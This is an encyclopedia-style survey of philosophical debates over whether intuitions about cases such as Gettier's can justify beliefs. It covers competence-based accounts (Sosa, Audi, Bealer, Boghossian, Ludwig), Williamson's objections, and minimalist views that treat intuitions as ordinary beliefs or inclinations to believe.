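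### Sosa and Audi: abilities and adequate understanding

Ernest Sosa's account leaves more room for error. As Boghossian presents it, an intuition is an attraction to assent to a proposition, based merely on understanding it. The intuition justifies a belief if and only if it comes from an ability to tell, from that understanding alone, whether the proposition is true. Someone can feel this attraction without believing the proposition, so people who have worked out that the heap principle is false can still have the intuition that it is true. Ludwig's definition seems to rule this out, since they no longer judge that the principle is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an objection to his definition.

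Boghossian objects that we can criticise an attraction to assent, but not an experience such as seeing an apple. He thinks that if intuitions can be criticised in this way, justification can't start with them. Sosa can answer that intuitions don't need to be beyond criticism, because what matters is the ability behind them. Whether that is a good answer depends on reliabilism, which Sosa accepts and Boghossian thinks hopeless.

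Robert Audi's version is about propositions. In *Self-Evidence* (1999), he called a proposition self-evident if it is true and an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it, and if anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding thereby knows it. A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. Most people have to think for a moment about whose parents are whose to see that if there had never been any siblings, there would never have been any first cousins, but they don't need any evidence beyond what they grasp by thinking it through.

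Audi's definition also requires only that people who understand a self-evident proposition have a justification for believing it. They need not use that justification or believe the proposition. This allowed him to hold that moral principles, such as W. D. Ross's principle that we have a prima facie duty to keep our promises, are self-evident even though able philosophers reject them. But "adequate" understanding could come to mean understanding "good enough to see that it is true", and then the definition would explain nothing. Audi needs some independent test of adequate understanding, such as being able to apply the principle to cases and to distinguish it from similar ones.

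### Bealer and the multigon

Bealer tried to explain exactly why understanding should lead to truth. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, he begins with the fact that people can have a concept without understanding it properly. In Tyler Burge's example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He has beliefs about arthritis but misunderstands what it is, since arthritis affects only joints. Bealer's theory is about possessing a concept "determinately", meaning without such mistakes or gaps.

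Imagine a woman who starts to use a new word, "multigon". She applies it to pentagons, octagons and figures with a thousand sides. She never defines it, and by chance she has never asked herself whether it applies to triangles or rectangles. Suppose that the word expresses a definite concept and that she possesses this concept determinately. There are two candidates for what a multigon is:

- a closed plane figure with straight sides, or
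- a closed plane figure with five or more straight sides.

In Bealer's example, a woman who determinately possesses the concept of a multigon wonders whether a triangle or rectangle could be one. She is intelligent, attentive and undistracted. According to Bealer, if a multigon is any closed figure with straight sides, it will seem to her that a triangle could be one. If a multigon must have at least five sides, it will seem to her that a triangle could not. If she had the opposite intuition in either case, Bealer thinks we would say either that she had not determinately possessed the concept or that something had interfered with her thinking.

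He generalises from this example by describing an ideal inquiry. A person collects intuitions that bear on some proposition, such as the proposition that being a multigon is the same as being a closed straight-sided figure, and builds the best theory that fits them. The person settles the proposition "with a priori stability" if the theory affirms it and would go on affirming it however much the person's intelligence, memory, attention and stock of concepts improved, as long as the person still understood the proposition in the same way. In a first version, Bealer's analysis of determinate understanding then has two parts:

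1. Correctness: if the person could settle with a priori stability that the proposition is true, then it is true.
2. Completeness: if the proposition is true, then the person could settle with a priori stability that it is true.

The completeness condition is too strong for some concepts. People can fully understand "water" without being able to work out by reflection alone that water is H₂O. Bealer therefore weakens the condition, so that someone who understands "water" need only be able to work out that some counterpart of this claim could be true, in a place where people were in the same position as we are but a different liquid filled the lakes. He also thinks that understanding concepts such as *beech* and *elm* takes a certain number of true beliefs about the trees. But he holds that "know", "reason", "good" and most other central terms of philosophy are not like "water", because our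 surroundings don't contribute to their meaning.

This explains the reliability of the woman's intuitions without requiring any signal to pass from abstract shapes to her mind. Having mostly correct intuitions in good conditions is part of what it is to possess the concept determinately, so she cannot possess it that way, think well, and still have mostly wrong intuitions about multigons.

Bealer also argues that a basic source of evidence must have a *necessary* connection with the truth, not merely a lawful one. He imagines a creature whose guesses about very difficult mathematical propositions are always right because, without its knowing, they come by telepathy from cleverer beings on another planet. A law of nature makes its guesses perfectly reliable, but Bealer thinks they plainly give it no evidence. He thinks concept possession gives intuition the necessary connection with the truth.

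For Bealer, possessing a concept does not guarantee correct intuitions about it. Even in excellent conditions, he requires only that the theory someone builds from their intuitions be right about most of them, which leaves room for paradoxes. Those conditions may also be unattainable for any actual person. In another of his examples, a woman applies the word "chromic" to red, blue and purple but not to black or white, and she has never seen grey. She can possess the concept determinately even if seeing grey would kill her, provided that someone in her position with a greater capacity for experience would have the right intuition about whether grey is chromic. Bealer thinks that human beings approach these conditions only by working together over generations, and he says it is an open question whether we will ever get close enough.

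Bealer's theory gives us reason to trust our intuitions to the extent that we possess our concepts determinately and think well. He argues that it is *possible* to possess most of the central concepts of philosophy determinately, and it would be odd to deny that. But this doesn't show that the readers of Gettier's paper possess the concept of knowledge determinately, and we can't show it by noting that their intuitions are correct, because that is what we wanted to find out. Bealer's best reply is that the risk of error is smallest for simple propositions, and he regards the verdict on Gettier's cases as a simple one.

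### Two ways for understanding to justify

Boghossian spent years defending the view that understanding alone can justify some beliefs, but later concluded that understanding was not enough. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), he argues that philosophers had conflated two accounts.

On a *constitutive* account, being disposed to accept a certain claim is part of what it is to understand it. Someone who hears that Mary ate the apple and the pear, and feels no inclination to conclude that she ate the apple, doesn't understand "and". This is a claim about what understanding is, so a defender must still explain why the inclination should be *justified*. Boghossian once proposed that people who reason as their concepts require are not being irresponsible, provided the concepts are in good order. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, objects that reasoning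 without being irresponsible is not enough to give someone a reason to believe the conclusion.

On a *basis* account, understanding is the ground on which someone accepts a claim. For example, a quadrilateral is a closed figure made of four line segments joined end to end. This definition doesn't mention angles, and a child could grasp it without having thought about them. But grasping it lets the child work out that every quadrilateral has four interior angles.

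Gettier's verdict fits neither account easily. It simply strikes readers that Smith doesn't know. They don't deduce this from a definition of knowledge, since the only definition they had been taught implies that he does. They also don't know which feature of his situation prevents him from knowing, which epistemologists have been arguing about ever since. Boghossian asks how the reader's understanding could justify the verdict when it supplies no premise from which the verdict follows. He answers that understanding gives the reader an *intuition* of the kind Bealer described, and the intuition justifies the belief.

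This was a large concession, since much of the appeal of explaining a priori knowledge by understanding had been that it did away with intuitions. *Meaning, Understanding, and A Priori Knowledge* (Teixeira 2018) also criticises such explanations to motivate a return to rational intuition. If they are right, competence may explain where good intuitions come from, but it doesn't replace the account on which seemings justify beliefs. Ludwig and Sosa can resist this conclusion, because neither thinks the justification has to be accessible from the believer's point of view.

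### Peter, Stephen and the vixens

The most influential objection to all these views is that people can fully understand a claim and still reject it. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson describes two native speakers of English who do not accept even a sentence as obvious as "Every vixen is a vixen".

Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. Most logicians today consider this a mistake, but it is a respectable one with a long history. Peter has also become convinced, from the internet, that there are no foxes and that the intelligence services have faked the evidence for them. If there are no foxes, there are no vixens, so Peter concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

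Stephen worries about vagueness. Foxes evolved gradually, so some of their distant ancestors were borderline cases of foxes. Stephen thinks that when an animal is a borderline vixen, the claim that it is a vixen is neither true nor false. In the three-valued logic he favours, "If it is a vixen, then it is a vixen" is also neither true nor false, because both halves lack a truth value. He also thinks that a general claim is true only if all its instances are, so he does not accept that every vixen is a vixen.

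Both men have odd theories, but Williamson denies that either misunderstands English. They learned "every" and "vixen" in the usual way, and they talk about animals as fluently as anyone. If somebody talked Peter out of his conspiracy theory, he would say that he had been wrong about foxes, and nobody would think that he had just learned a word. Williamson thinks a sufficiently determined theorist could reject any sentence while still understanding it. If so, people can understand any claim, however trivial, without accepting it. Some epistemologists do reject the claim that whoever knows something believes it.

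The argument between Williamson and Boghossian ran for nearly twenty years and fills much of their joint book, *Debating the A Priori* (2020). Boghossian's main reply is that understanding requires only a disposition to accept a claim when one considers it by itself, and that theoretical worries can override this disposition. He borrows from Christopher Peacocke the idea that someone who understands "and" finds certain inferences *primitively* compelling, that is, compelling without support from anything else they believe. Peter and Stephen may find "Every vixen is a vixen" as compelling as the rest of us do, and withhold assent because of their theories. Williamson accepts that a disposition can survive being overridden, as a prisoner in handcuffs may still be disposed to hit out.

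But Williamson thinks the pull can also fade. His example is an expert on logic who comes to doubt, for sophisticated reasons, that "A and B" always entails A. Boghossian's *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020) calls her Vanna. After years of resisting the inference, she no longer feels any temptation to make it. Williamson says she still understands "and". She remembers what the temptation was like, expects other people to feel it, and can explain to them why she thinks they are mistaken. She feels like someone who has struggled free of the prejudices of the community she grew up in.

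Boghossian replies that this begs the question, since they are arguing about whether she still has our concept. He accepts that she does as long as she can say that she sees the appeal of the inference but thinks it fails in, say, quantum mechanics. If she has no idea why anyone would find it compelling, he suspects that she now means something slightly different by "and". Her expertise doesn't rule this out. Einstein was an expert on simultaneity, and "simultaneous" came to express a new concept in his theory.

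Boghossian asks us to imagine a child who is supposed to have just learned the word "and", has no views about logic, and sees no reason to think that Mary ate the apple if she ate the apple and the pear. We would say that the child hadn't learned the word. He argues that if we don't credit Vanna, Williamson's deviant logician, with understanding because of her theories, the child should be just as convincing an example. (In *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic*, he had already argued that Simon, an earlier deviant logician of Williamson's, was not an intelligible counterexample.) Williamson's last reply, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), compares Vanna with a novice in mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake, which does not look like losing a concept.

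The child is a less damaging comparison than Boghossian thinks, because Vanna may have the concept in virtue of her history, which the child lacks. But Williamson's novice is not decisive either, since the temptation to make a mistake was presumably never part of understanding the subject. The two sides are left with different judgments about whether Vanna means what we mean, and these are themselves judgments about an unusual imaginary case.

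Paolo Casalegno's example avoids the problem of lapsed experts. He imagines another Mary, whose disability prevents her from making any inferences, but who can look at a table and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. It is natural to say that she knows what "and" means. Boghossian replies that she may not have fully mastered it, and that it is hard to see how the example would work for "if". He adds that even if she does understand "and", she does so because of *some* competence with it. There may therefore be several ways to understand the word, each involving a link between understanding and use.

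Wright thinks both men started from a false assumption. Understanding a concept means knowing how to use it properly, and someone can have that knowledge without being disposed to use the concept at all. For example, people who refuse to use the insulting word "Boche" for Germans understand it very well. Wright suggests that speakers are expected to go along with the use a concept requires unless they have a reason not to. Peter and Stephen have reasons, though bad ones, so their dissent would not be evidence about whether the rest of us are justified in going along.

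The constitutive account was never a very promising explanation of the verdict on Smith, and the basis account survives the objection better. Suppose a woman in New York sees a fox but believes that there are no foxes there, only a local breed of dog that looks like them. Seeing the fox gives her a good reason to believe that it is one, but her background belief prevents her from using that reason. Boghossian says that understanding can likewise give an expert a justification that the expert's theories obscure, and Audi's definition allows for this too. Williamson replies that the justification is out of reach for someone like Vanna, who has lost even the inclination to agree. That may be true of her, but it doesn't show that the justification is out of reach for everyone else. Williamson's cases refute the claim that understanding forces people to agree, but not the weaker claim that it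 entitles them to.

### Infallibility and defective concepts

Ludwig defines intuitions as judgments that come solely from competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on this definition, it seems that intuitions can't be false. This infallibility is limited, because Ludwig allows that a judgment can seem to be an intuition when it isn't. Similarly, nobody can remember locking a door that they left unlocked, but people are often wrong about whether they remember. The encyclopedia adds that we can't directly observe the unconscious causes of our beliefs, so it is hard to tell by introspection whether we are having an intuition in Ludwig's sense. Sosa and Bealer avoid the infallibility objection because they allow that genuine intuitions can be false.

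A harder problem arises when competence itself leads to error. Everyone who has mastered the word "true" is inclined to accept that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them. But this principle implies that the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true. The contradiction seems to come from using the word exactly as we learned to.

Ludwig, following Gottlob Frege, says that a word whose rules lead to contradictions does not express a concept. When we run thought experiments with such a word, we learn only about our practice of using it. This keeps his account consistent, but it means that competence with a word yields truth only when the word expresses a concept, and competent users can't always tell whether it does, as mathematicians found with sets.

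Boghossian's proposal had the same weak point. He said that people may rely blindly on the inferences a concept requires if the concept is not *defective*, meaning roughly that having it doesn't commit them to any further belief about the world that might turn out false. Wright asks why, once we know that some concepts are defective, responsible thinkers shouldn't have to check theirs first. If they did, they would have to examine the concept of "and" before drawing any conclusion with it, and they would need "and" to do so. It seems more reasonable to trust a concept until there is some sign of trouble. On that view, competence provides prima facie justification, and the discovery that a concept is defective is a defeater.

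### Are such judgments only about our concepts?

If the verdict on Smith comes from our concept of knowledge, perhaps it is evidence only about that concept. Alvin Goldman accepts something close to this. He and Joel Pust have argued that a person's intuitions about cases are good evidence about that person's own concept, since the concept helps to cause them. This view makes it easy to understand why intuitions are reliable, and it makes the analysis of knowledge a study of something in people's heads.

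Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers should study knowledge itself rather than our concept of it, just as a geologist who wants to understand gold studies samples of gold rather than what people think gold is. He holds that knowledge is a natural phenomenon, found in other animals as well as humans, and that our concept of it may be incomplete or mistaken. In his view, intuitions may help us pick out some clear examples at the start, but after that we should investigate the examples.

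Ludwig replies that the objection confuses using a concept with talking about one. The judgment that Smith doesn't know is about Smith, just as the judgment that squares have four sides is about squares. The claim that *my concept of knowledge* doesn't apply to Smith is instead about me, and I would need evidence about my own mind or speech to support it. Judgments that come from good eyesight are usually not about eyes, and a judgment can likewise come from a concept without being about that concept.

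That answers the version of the objection on which we would learn only about ourselves, but Kornblith has a stronger point. Competence with "gold" lets people make judgments about gold, but it isn't enough for them to know that gold has atomic number 79. Ludwig and Bealer agree, and both treat words for natural kinds as exceptions. The disagreement is therefore about whether "knowledge" is more like "gold" or more like "multigon". Bealer says it is like "multigon", because what "know" means does not depend on hidden facts about our surroundings. Kornblith would deny this, and calling knowledge a central concept of philosophy doesn't settle the matter.

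In *Intuitions, Conceptual Engineering, and Conceptual Fixed Points*, Eklund raises a different difficulty, which remains even if Ludwig is right. Intuitions that come from competence concern our actual concept of knowledge, or the property it stands for, and it would be surprising if that concept were the most useful one for theorising. The everyday concept of weight, for example, is not the best one for physics, and someone with flawless intuitions about what is heavy would still need the concept of mass. So Gettier's readers could be right that Smith doesn't know, and epistemologists might still do better to study something other than knowledge.

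### Where understanding may run out

Eklund also proposes a way of sorting intuitions. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. We tend to say that it isn't water. Suppose that the members of another community use the word "water" much as we do but all say, even when they know all the facts, that this liquid *is* water. The natural conclusion is that they mean something slightly different by the word. What people mean depends on how they use their words, so both communities can be right, which explains why each can rely on its own intuitions.

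Most of us think it would be wrong to push a large man off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even if that were the only way to save five people. If another community used "wrong" much as we do but all its members thought that pushing him was fine, we would say that they disagreed with us, not that they meant something different by the word, and at least one side would be mistaken. The explanation that worked for "water" doesn't apply here, so even if everyone agreed about the man on the bridge, that would not show that they were right.

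Boghossian reaches a similar conclusion by adapting an argument from G. E. Moore. Suppose somebody's concept of wrongness includes the rule that it is wrong to ignore another person's pain when one could easily relieve it. We can still sensibly ask whether that concept is the correct one, the one that picks out acts that deserve moral disapproval, whereas it would make no sense to ask this about a concept of quadrilaterals on which they have four sides. He concludes that if we can know moral principles a priori, our justification cannot come from understanding them alone. He thinks the same about the claim that nothing can be red and green all over, since a person could grasp the concept of red without having the concept of green, and having both concepts seems to be no more than having each.

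Competence theorists can reply that moral intuitions do reflect the meanings of moral words, as Frank Jackson's theory of ethics implies. They can also reply, as Audi would, that Boghossian's question can be sensible even when the answer is self-evident, since self-evident claims needn't be obvious. But the burden of proof is on them here, so competence supports the verdict on Thomson's transplant surgeon less strongly than it supports the claim that squares have four sides. The verdict on Smith is harder to classify. Eklund would group "knows" with "water", but saying that someone knows something arguably expresses a kind of approval, which would make "knows" more like "wrong".

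A judgment may also draw on more than understanding without anyone noticing. In an example that Wright discusses, Williamson imagines Norman, who has learned "red" and "crimson" separately from samples. Asked for the first time whether all crimson things are red, Norman pictures something crimson and sees that it is red. He has also learned to recognise recent volumes of the reference book *Who's Who*, and he can judge that they are all red in the same way, by picturing one. Nobody thinks that understanding the phrase "recent volume of *Who's Who*" is enough to tell us the colour of the cover. Williamson concludes that experience can train a skill beyond what understanding the words requires, and that we use such skills in the armchair. Wright doubts that this is how we know that crimson things are red. But if readers judge Smith's case with a skill like Norman's, Ludwig's word "solely" does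 not apply to their judgments.

Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers' cases are especially likely to fall outside our conceptual competence. In everyday life, the features we use to classify things usually occur together. For example, people who have good evidence for a true belief are nearly always right because of that evidence, not by luck. Philosophers deliberately separate such features to find out which of them matters. Machery thinks we judge these cases poorly, citing surveys in which verdicts vary with people's backgrounds and with how a story is told. Similarly, someone who has learned to recognise coins by size and colour will do very well in a shop, but will struggle to identify a coin that has the size of one and the colour of another.

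Bealer's multigon example seems to point the other way, since triangles were new to the woman and she judged them correctly. But Bealer stipulated that she possessed the concept determinately, and Machery asks whether everyday practice has given us such a concept of knowledge. When our concepts leave a case open, Ludwig advises us to say so and resist giving a verdict. He thinks the right answer to Gettier's cases is obvious. He is less confident about ethics, where it often takes considerable effort to screen out distractions, so on his account the first answer that comes to mind about the surgeon may not be an intuition.

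## Intuitions as ordinary beliefs or inclinations to believe

Some philosophers think there is nothing special about intuitive judgments. They hold that judging that Smith doesn't know about the coins is as ordinary as judging that a neighbour doesn't know her car has a flat tyre. They reject Bengson's view that such a judgment needs a distinctive conscious state and Ludwig's view that it needs a pure source in our concepts. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery calls views of this kind minimalist.

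### Opinions and tendencies

David Lewis wrote in 1983 that intuitions are simply opinions, and that philosophical theories are opinions too. Some are about particular cases and some are general, and we hold some more firmly than others. On this view, when the verdict on Smith conflicts with the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, two opinions conflict, and the philosopher has to decide which one to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two attractions of this account: it adds no new kind of mental state to psychology, and people usually do believe what they find intuitive.

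But people don't always believe what they find intuitive, as the heap principle shows. Peter van Inwagen (1997) allowed for this by suggesting that some intuitions are only tendencies that make a belief attractive without taking us "all the way to acceptance". Nimtz (2010) likewise holds that an intuition is either a belief or an inclination to believe.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, say that all intuitions are inclinations to believe, not ordinary beliefs. They use this to argue that philosophers don't treat intuitions as evidence, whether or not they should. They hold that a mental state can supply evidence in two ways, and that intuition fails a test for each.

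When someone seems to see rain, that is evidence that it is raining, and it doesn't much matter who that person is. If a friend at the window says she can see rain, I take my umbrella. But philosophers don't usually adopt a philosophical belief because somebody else finds it intuitive, so Earlenbaugh and Molyneux conclude that philosophers don't treat intuitions themselves as evidence.

If I believe that it is raining, I can use "it is raining" as a premise. I can do the same if I merely suspect it, because nobody can suspect something while giving it no chance of being true. But I can hope for rain while being certain that there won't be any, and "I hope it's raining, so I must take my umbrella" is a bad inference. Like hope, an intuition can persist when we are certain that its content is false. For example, the principle that every condition picks out a set still strikes people as true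 after they have learned that it leads to a contradiction and give it no credence.

If intuitions are inclinations to believe, they tend to lead to beliefs just as an inclination to eat cake tends to lead to eating cake. A person's inclinations produce beliefs in that person, not in others. Someone who says "I believe it because I find it intuitive" is explaining their belief as they might explain eating the cake, by saying that they wanted to. An argument that starts from premises its audience is inclined to believe will probably persuade them, but persuading people is different from giving them evidence. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux apply this view to their own paper, saying that they are merely inclined to believe its intuitive claims and hope their readers are too.

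Earlenbaugh and Molyneux also argue that inclinations have the right structure. John may fail to find a claim intuitive because he has never thought about it, because he finds it unintuitive, or because he finds its opposite intuitive. In these cases he has, respectively, no inclination to believe the claim, an inclination *not* to believe it, and an inclination to believe its opposite. If an intuition were a simple relation between John and a proposition, it could only hold, fail to hold, or hold to the opposite proposition, so it couldn't account for his finding a claim unintuitive. Some people say that they find the set principle intuitive but aren't inclined to believe it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that these people still have a weaker inclination to believe it, just as a dieter can want the cake but want more strongly to keep to the diet.

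The argument that intuitions are inclinations to believe is more convincing than the argument that they are not evidence. Someone who holds that seemings justify beliefs needs only the first way of supplying evidence, so the argument against evidence depends on the comparison with sight. A simpler explanation of why we don't rely on other people's intuitions is that we can usually consult our own. I can't see out of my friend's window, but I can think about Smith for myself. I also don't rely on her word that seven and five make twelve. And philosophers do pay some attention to other people's verdicts. Thomson, for example, reported that everyone she had asked agreed about the surgeon.

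### Judging what would be so

Williamson also thinks that intuitive judgments are ordinary, but he draws a much more optimistic conclusion. In his view, conceptual competence only lets us ask philosophical questions, and we answer them with the abilities we use everywhere else. Williamson (2007), in *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, points out that humans did not evolve under pressure to do philosophy, so we should expect philosophers to use everyday abilities, perhaps with some extra training, rather than a special faculty.

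The ability Williamson has in mind is judging what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose you are in the mountains and see a rock slide down the slope into a bush. You wonder where it would have gone if the bush had not been there. You picture the rock sliding on and bouncing down the slope, and you conclude that it would have ended in the lake. You could have pictured it rising into the air or sticking to the slope, but you didn't, because your sense of how rocks move controls what you imagine. Williamson describes this as running "off-line" the same ability we use when we watch a moving ball and predict where it will land.

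Some such judgments classify an imagined case rather than predict what would happen in it. To judge whether a party with twelve guests would have counted as large, you apply the word "large" to the imagined party just as you would to a real one, without working out what the guests would do next. On Williamson's account, Gettier's readers apply the word "know" in the same way. They suppose that someone is in Smith's position and judge that this person would have a justified true belief without knowledge.

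Gettier's argument also requires that Smith's situation be possible, and it may seem that only a special faculty could tell us what is possible in the philosopher's very broad sense. Williamson answers with a short piece of logic that uses two principles:

1. If A could not be true without B being true, then if A were true, B would be true.
2. If B would be true if A were true, and A is possible, then B is possible.

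Let B be a contradiction. If A is impossible, it can't be true at all, so it can't be true without B being true. By the first principle, B would then be true if A were. Conversely, suppose that B would be true if A were. If A were possible, the second principle would make B possible, which it isn't, so A must be impossible. Therefore A is impossible if and only if a contradiction would be true if A were. Anyone who can judge what would be true if something else were already has the ability needed to judge what is possible.

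This shows that we need no special faculty, but not what justifies our judgments. A rationalist can agree that we judge Smith's case by imagining it and still say that our understanding of knowledge justifies the judgment.

Williamson's best evidence that imagination isn't what makes critics uneasy about thought experiments comes from real cases. Suppose a man sets his watch at three o'clock by a clock that happened to stop at three. He has a justified true belief about the time, but he doesn't know what time it is. Williamson (2019), in *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology*, reports that he has tricked lecture audiences into such situations, and says that the critics are just as uneasy about the verdict when the case is real. If so, they doubt our everyday ability to tell who knows what.

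Jonathan Ichikawa objects that Williamson makes thought experiments depend too much on luck. The story of the stopped clock doesn't mention whether the man also heard the church bells strike three. Suppose he would in fact have heard them if the story had come true. He would then have known the time, and it would be false that anyone in the story would lack knowledge. But we wouldn't think the thought experiment had failed, since we never meant to include the bells. Williamson took up the objection in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg* (2009). The objection is about how to state Gettier's premise, so it could be right even if we judge the case with everyday abilities.

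### Evidence about Smith or about ourselves

A sceptic asks a woman who is looking at an apple what her evidence is. She says that there is an apple on the table. The sceptic points out that she may be dreaming, so she says only that it looks to her as if there is an apple. The sceptic then asks how she can infer a fact about apples from a fact about her mind, and she struggles to answer.

Williamson thinks that philosophers who call their evidence "intuitions" have made the same retreat. *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (Williamson 2004) argues that we start to call our judgments intuitions when we have a sceptic about judgment in mind. If our only evidence is that we are inclined to believe that Smith doesn't know, we need some way to get from there to the conclusion that he doesn't, and Williamson says that this gap "is not easily bridged". He thinks we should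 refuse to retreat. On his view, our evidence is that a person in Smith's position doesn't know, and most of the evidence in philosophy is likewise about things other than our minds.

According to Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, Williamson thinks people make this mistake because they assume that inquirers can always, in principle, agree on what counts as evidence. A philosopher who disputes the verdict on Smith may still agree that most of us are inclined to accept it, so the inclination looks like common ground. Williamson rejects the assumption. Someone who doubts reason itself will dispute almost everything we could offer, but it doesn't follow that we have no evidence against them. Similarly, Lewis refused to debate philosophers who believe that some contradictions are true, and admitted that this was dogmatic.

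Weatherson agrees that not all evidence in philosophy is psychological. An argument against eating meat might include the premise that people can be healthy without it, and the argument would be much worse if the premise were only that this is *intuitively* so. But he doubts that many philosophers disagree, and he doesn't think the gap between a claim's being intuitive and its being true is always a problem. Suppose you know that Celtic will be champions if they won today, and a trusted friend tells you that they won. You could conclude that they are champions from the premise that they won or from the premise that your friend said so. The second argument has a gap, but it seems about as good as the first, because its premise is more secure. Perhaps the fact that we find it intuitive that Smith doesn't know is good evidence in the same way.

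The comparison helps only if we have reason to trust our inclinations as we trust the friend. Williamson gives a general reason. He thinks what our words refer to depends partly on what would give us the most knowledge, so it would be hard for a whole community to use "know" and be wrong most of the time. But he grants that this doesn't explain how we know in any particular case, so it doesn't explain how we know that the verdict on Smith is right.

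Williamson also identifies evidence with knowledge, so a false claim can never be evidence. If Smith does know after all, readers who were sure that he didn't lacked the evidence they thought they had, and they couldn't have discovered this by examining their own minds. A sceptic can therefore still ask which of our apparent facts are evidence. One commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) thought that Williamson had softened his position in a recent book by introducing the word "data" for something that need not be true, and that the sceptic could now restate the old argument as one about data.

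Williamson is right that philosophers, like botanists, don't have to argue from premises about minds. But this doesn't show that their premises are true. If people dispute the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case, citing the fact that he lacks it as evidence only restates the verdict.

### Sorting rocks

Kornblith and Michael Devitt also treat intuitive judgments as ordinary, but they think these judgments depend heavily on what we already believe about the world. Kornblith wants philosophers to study knowledge as geologists study gold. In his view, judgments about cases only pick out the first samples, and some of those may not be knowledge. Similarly, the feature that pieces of gold share may not be visible, and once geologists discover it, they will find that some of the shiny yellow rocks they collected are pyrite.

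Kornblith also uses background beliefs to explain why people agree so widely about cases: they share many of the same beliefs. (If he is right, agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people who share a mistaken belief will tend to make the same mistake.)

Devitt, whom Feltz and Bishop quote, holds that intuitive judgments are "empirical theory-laden central-processor responses to phenomena". By a central processor he means the part of the mind that does our general thinking, as opposed to a specialised system such as the one for recognising faces. On this view, an intuitive judgment is like any other judgment based on what we know, except that we make it quickly, with little or no conscious reasoning. For example, a mechanic may hear an engine and judge at once that the fan belt is slipping.

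On this view, better theories should lead to better intuitions. Feltz and Bishop give an example from physics. Most people, including some who have studied Newton, have roughly Aristotelian intuitions about how things move, but others who have studied Newton have Newtonian intuitions. Both groups can catch a ball and cross a road, but only the Newtonian intuitions describe motion at all accurately. If intuitions about knowledge are similar, they could serve us well in everyday life and still give us a poor theory of knowledge.

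The comparison with rocks has a weak point. A geologist can test a rock's density or dissolve it in acid, but it is less clear what an epistemologist should do with the samples. Kornblith proposes studying how knowledge works in animals and people. If someone objects that what he is studying isn't knowledge, though, he will need some judgments about which cases are knowledge to reply.

### What justification is left

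None of these philosophers thinks that the result is scepticism. Williamson accepts that ignorance and bias can distort our judgments about imaginary cases, but he says the same is true of all human thinking. Giving up such judgments would affect far more than philosophy. A doctor might judge that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he now has. This gives the doctor a reason to think that Jones took arsenic. Someone who denies that we ever know what would be true in a supposed situation has to reject the doctor's reasoning too.

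For Williamson, the verdict on Smith can be knowledge, and knowledge of any kind can count for or against a theory. He criticises reflective equilibrium for leaving out where our evidence comes from. A description of physics as bringing theories and opinions into agreement would be similarly incomplete if it never mentioned observation or experiment.

Feltz and Bishop take the more cautious view that intuitions about knowledge are reasonably reliable, but not reliable enough to be the only evidence, or perhaps even the main evidence, for a theory of what knowledge is. This answers BonJour's charge of intellectual suicide, because someone can distrust a source as the sole support for a theory and still use it as evidence. Andow (2016), in *Abduction by Philosophers*, finds that most critics of intuition, including Williamson and Kornblith, are similarly moderate. Despite their slogans, they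 all leave a role for ordinary judgments about cases.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux leave intuitions the smallest role as evidence. They allow that evolution may have given us some inclinations to believe that are worth attending to, just as it gave us a liking for sugar. The example isn't very reassuring, since a liking for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce but serves them badly now.

### Too many intuitions

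If intuitions are simply beliefs, then a woman's belief that she works for IBM is an intuition, which is a strange thing to say. The view that intuitions are dispositions to believe has the same problem. A man who would, if he turned round, believe that there is a dog behind him is disposed to believe it, but he has no intuition about the dog.

One reply is to count as intuitions only beliefs that people form without consciously inferring them from others. This still includes the belief that there is a cup on the desk, which comes from perception, and the belief that we had toast for breakfast, which comes from memory. We could exclude perception and memory by name or, like Sosa, count only inclinations to believe that come merely from understanding a proposition. Sosa's restriction excludes both beliefs, but it makes understanding a special source of intuitions, which Lewis and Williamson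 wanted to avoid.

Bealer also objected that a woman driving home in heavy traffic can be disposed to accept that every condition picks out a set without having an intuition about sets. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that we do attribute intuitions to people who are thinking about something else. For example, we can say at any time that Gettier has the intuition that Smith doesn't know. People notice their intuitions only when they are conscious of them, so concluding that intuitions are always conscious is like concluding that the refrigerator light is always on because we see it on whenever we open the door. Inclinations to believe that aren't intuitions are no counterexample either, because Earlenbaugh and Molyneux claim only that intuitions are one kind of inclination to believe. That claim can be informative even if most inclinations to believe aren't intuitions.

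Williamson responds to the objection by questioning what counts as an intuition. If intuitions include every judgment that we make without conscious reasoning, then we can't avoid relying on them, since all reasoning uses some judgments that we didn't reach by reasoning. If we exclude judgments based on perception, then the verdict that the man with the stopped clock doesn't know the time isn't an intuition when somebody reaches it by watching him set his watch. Counting only *philosophical* intuitions would seem to exclude the verdict too, since "know" is one of the most common verbs in English and "he doesn't know that it's three o'clock" is hardly a philosophical remark. Philosophers even call a theory counterintuitive for implying that there are no mountains, although we know that there are mountains by looking. Williamson advises philosophers to stop using the word "intuition" in these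 debates unless they can say what they mean by it.

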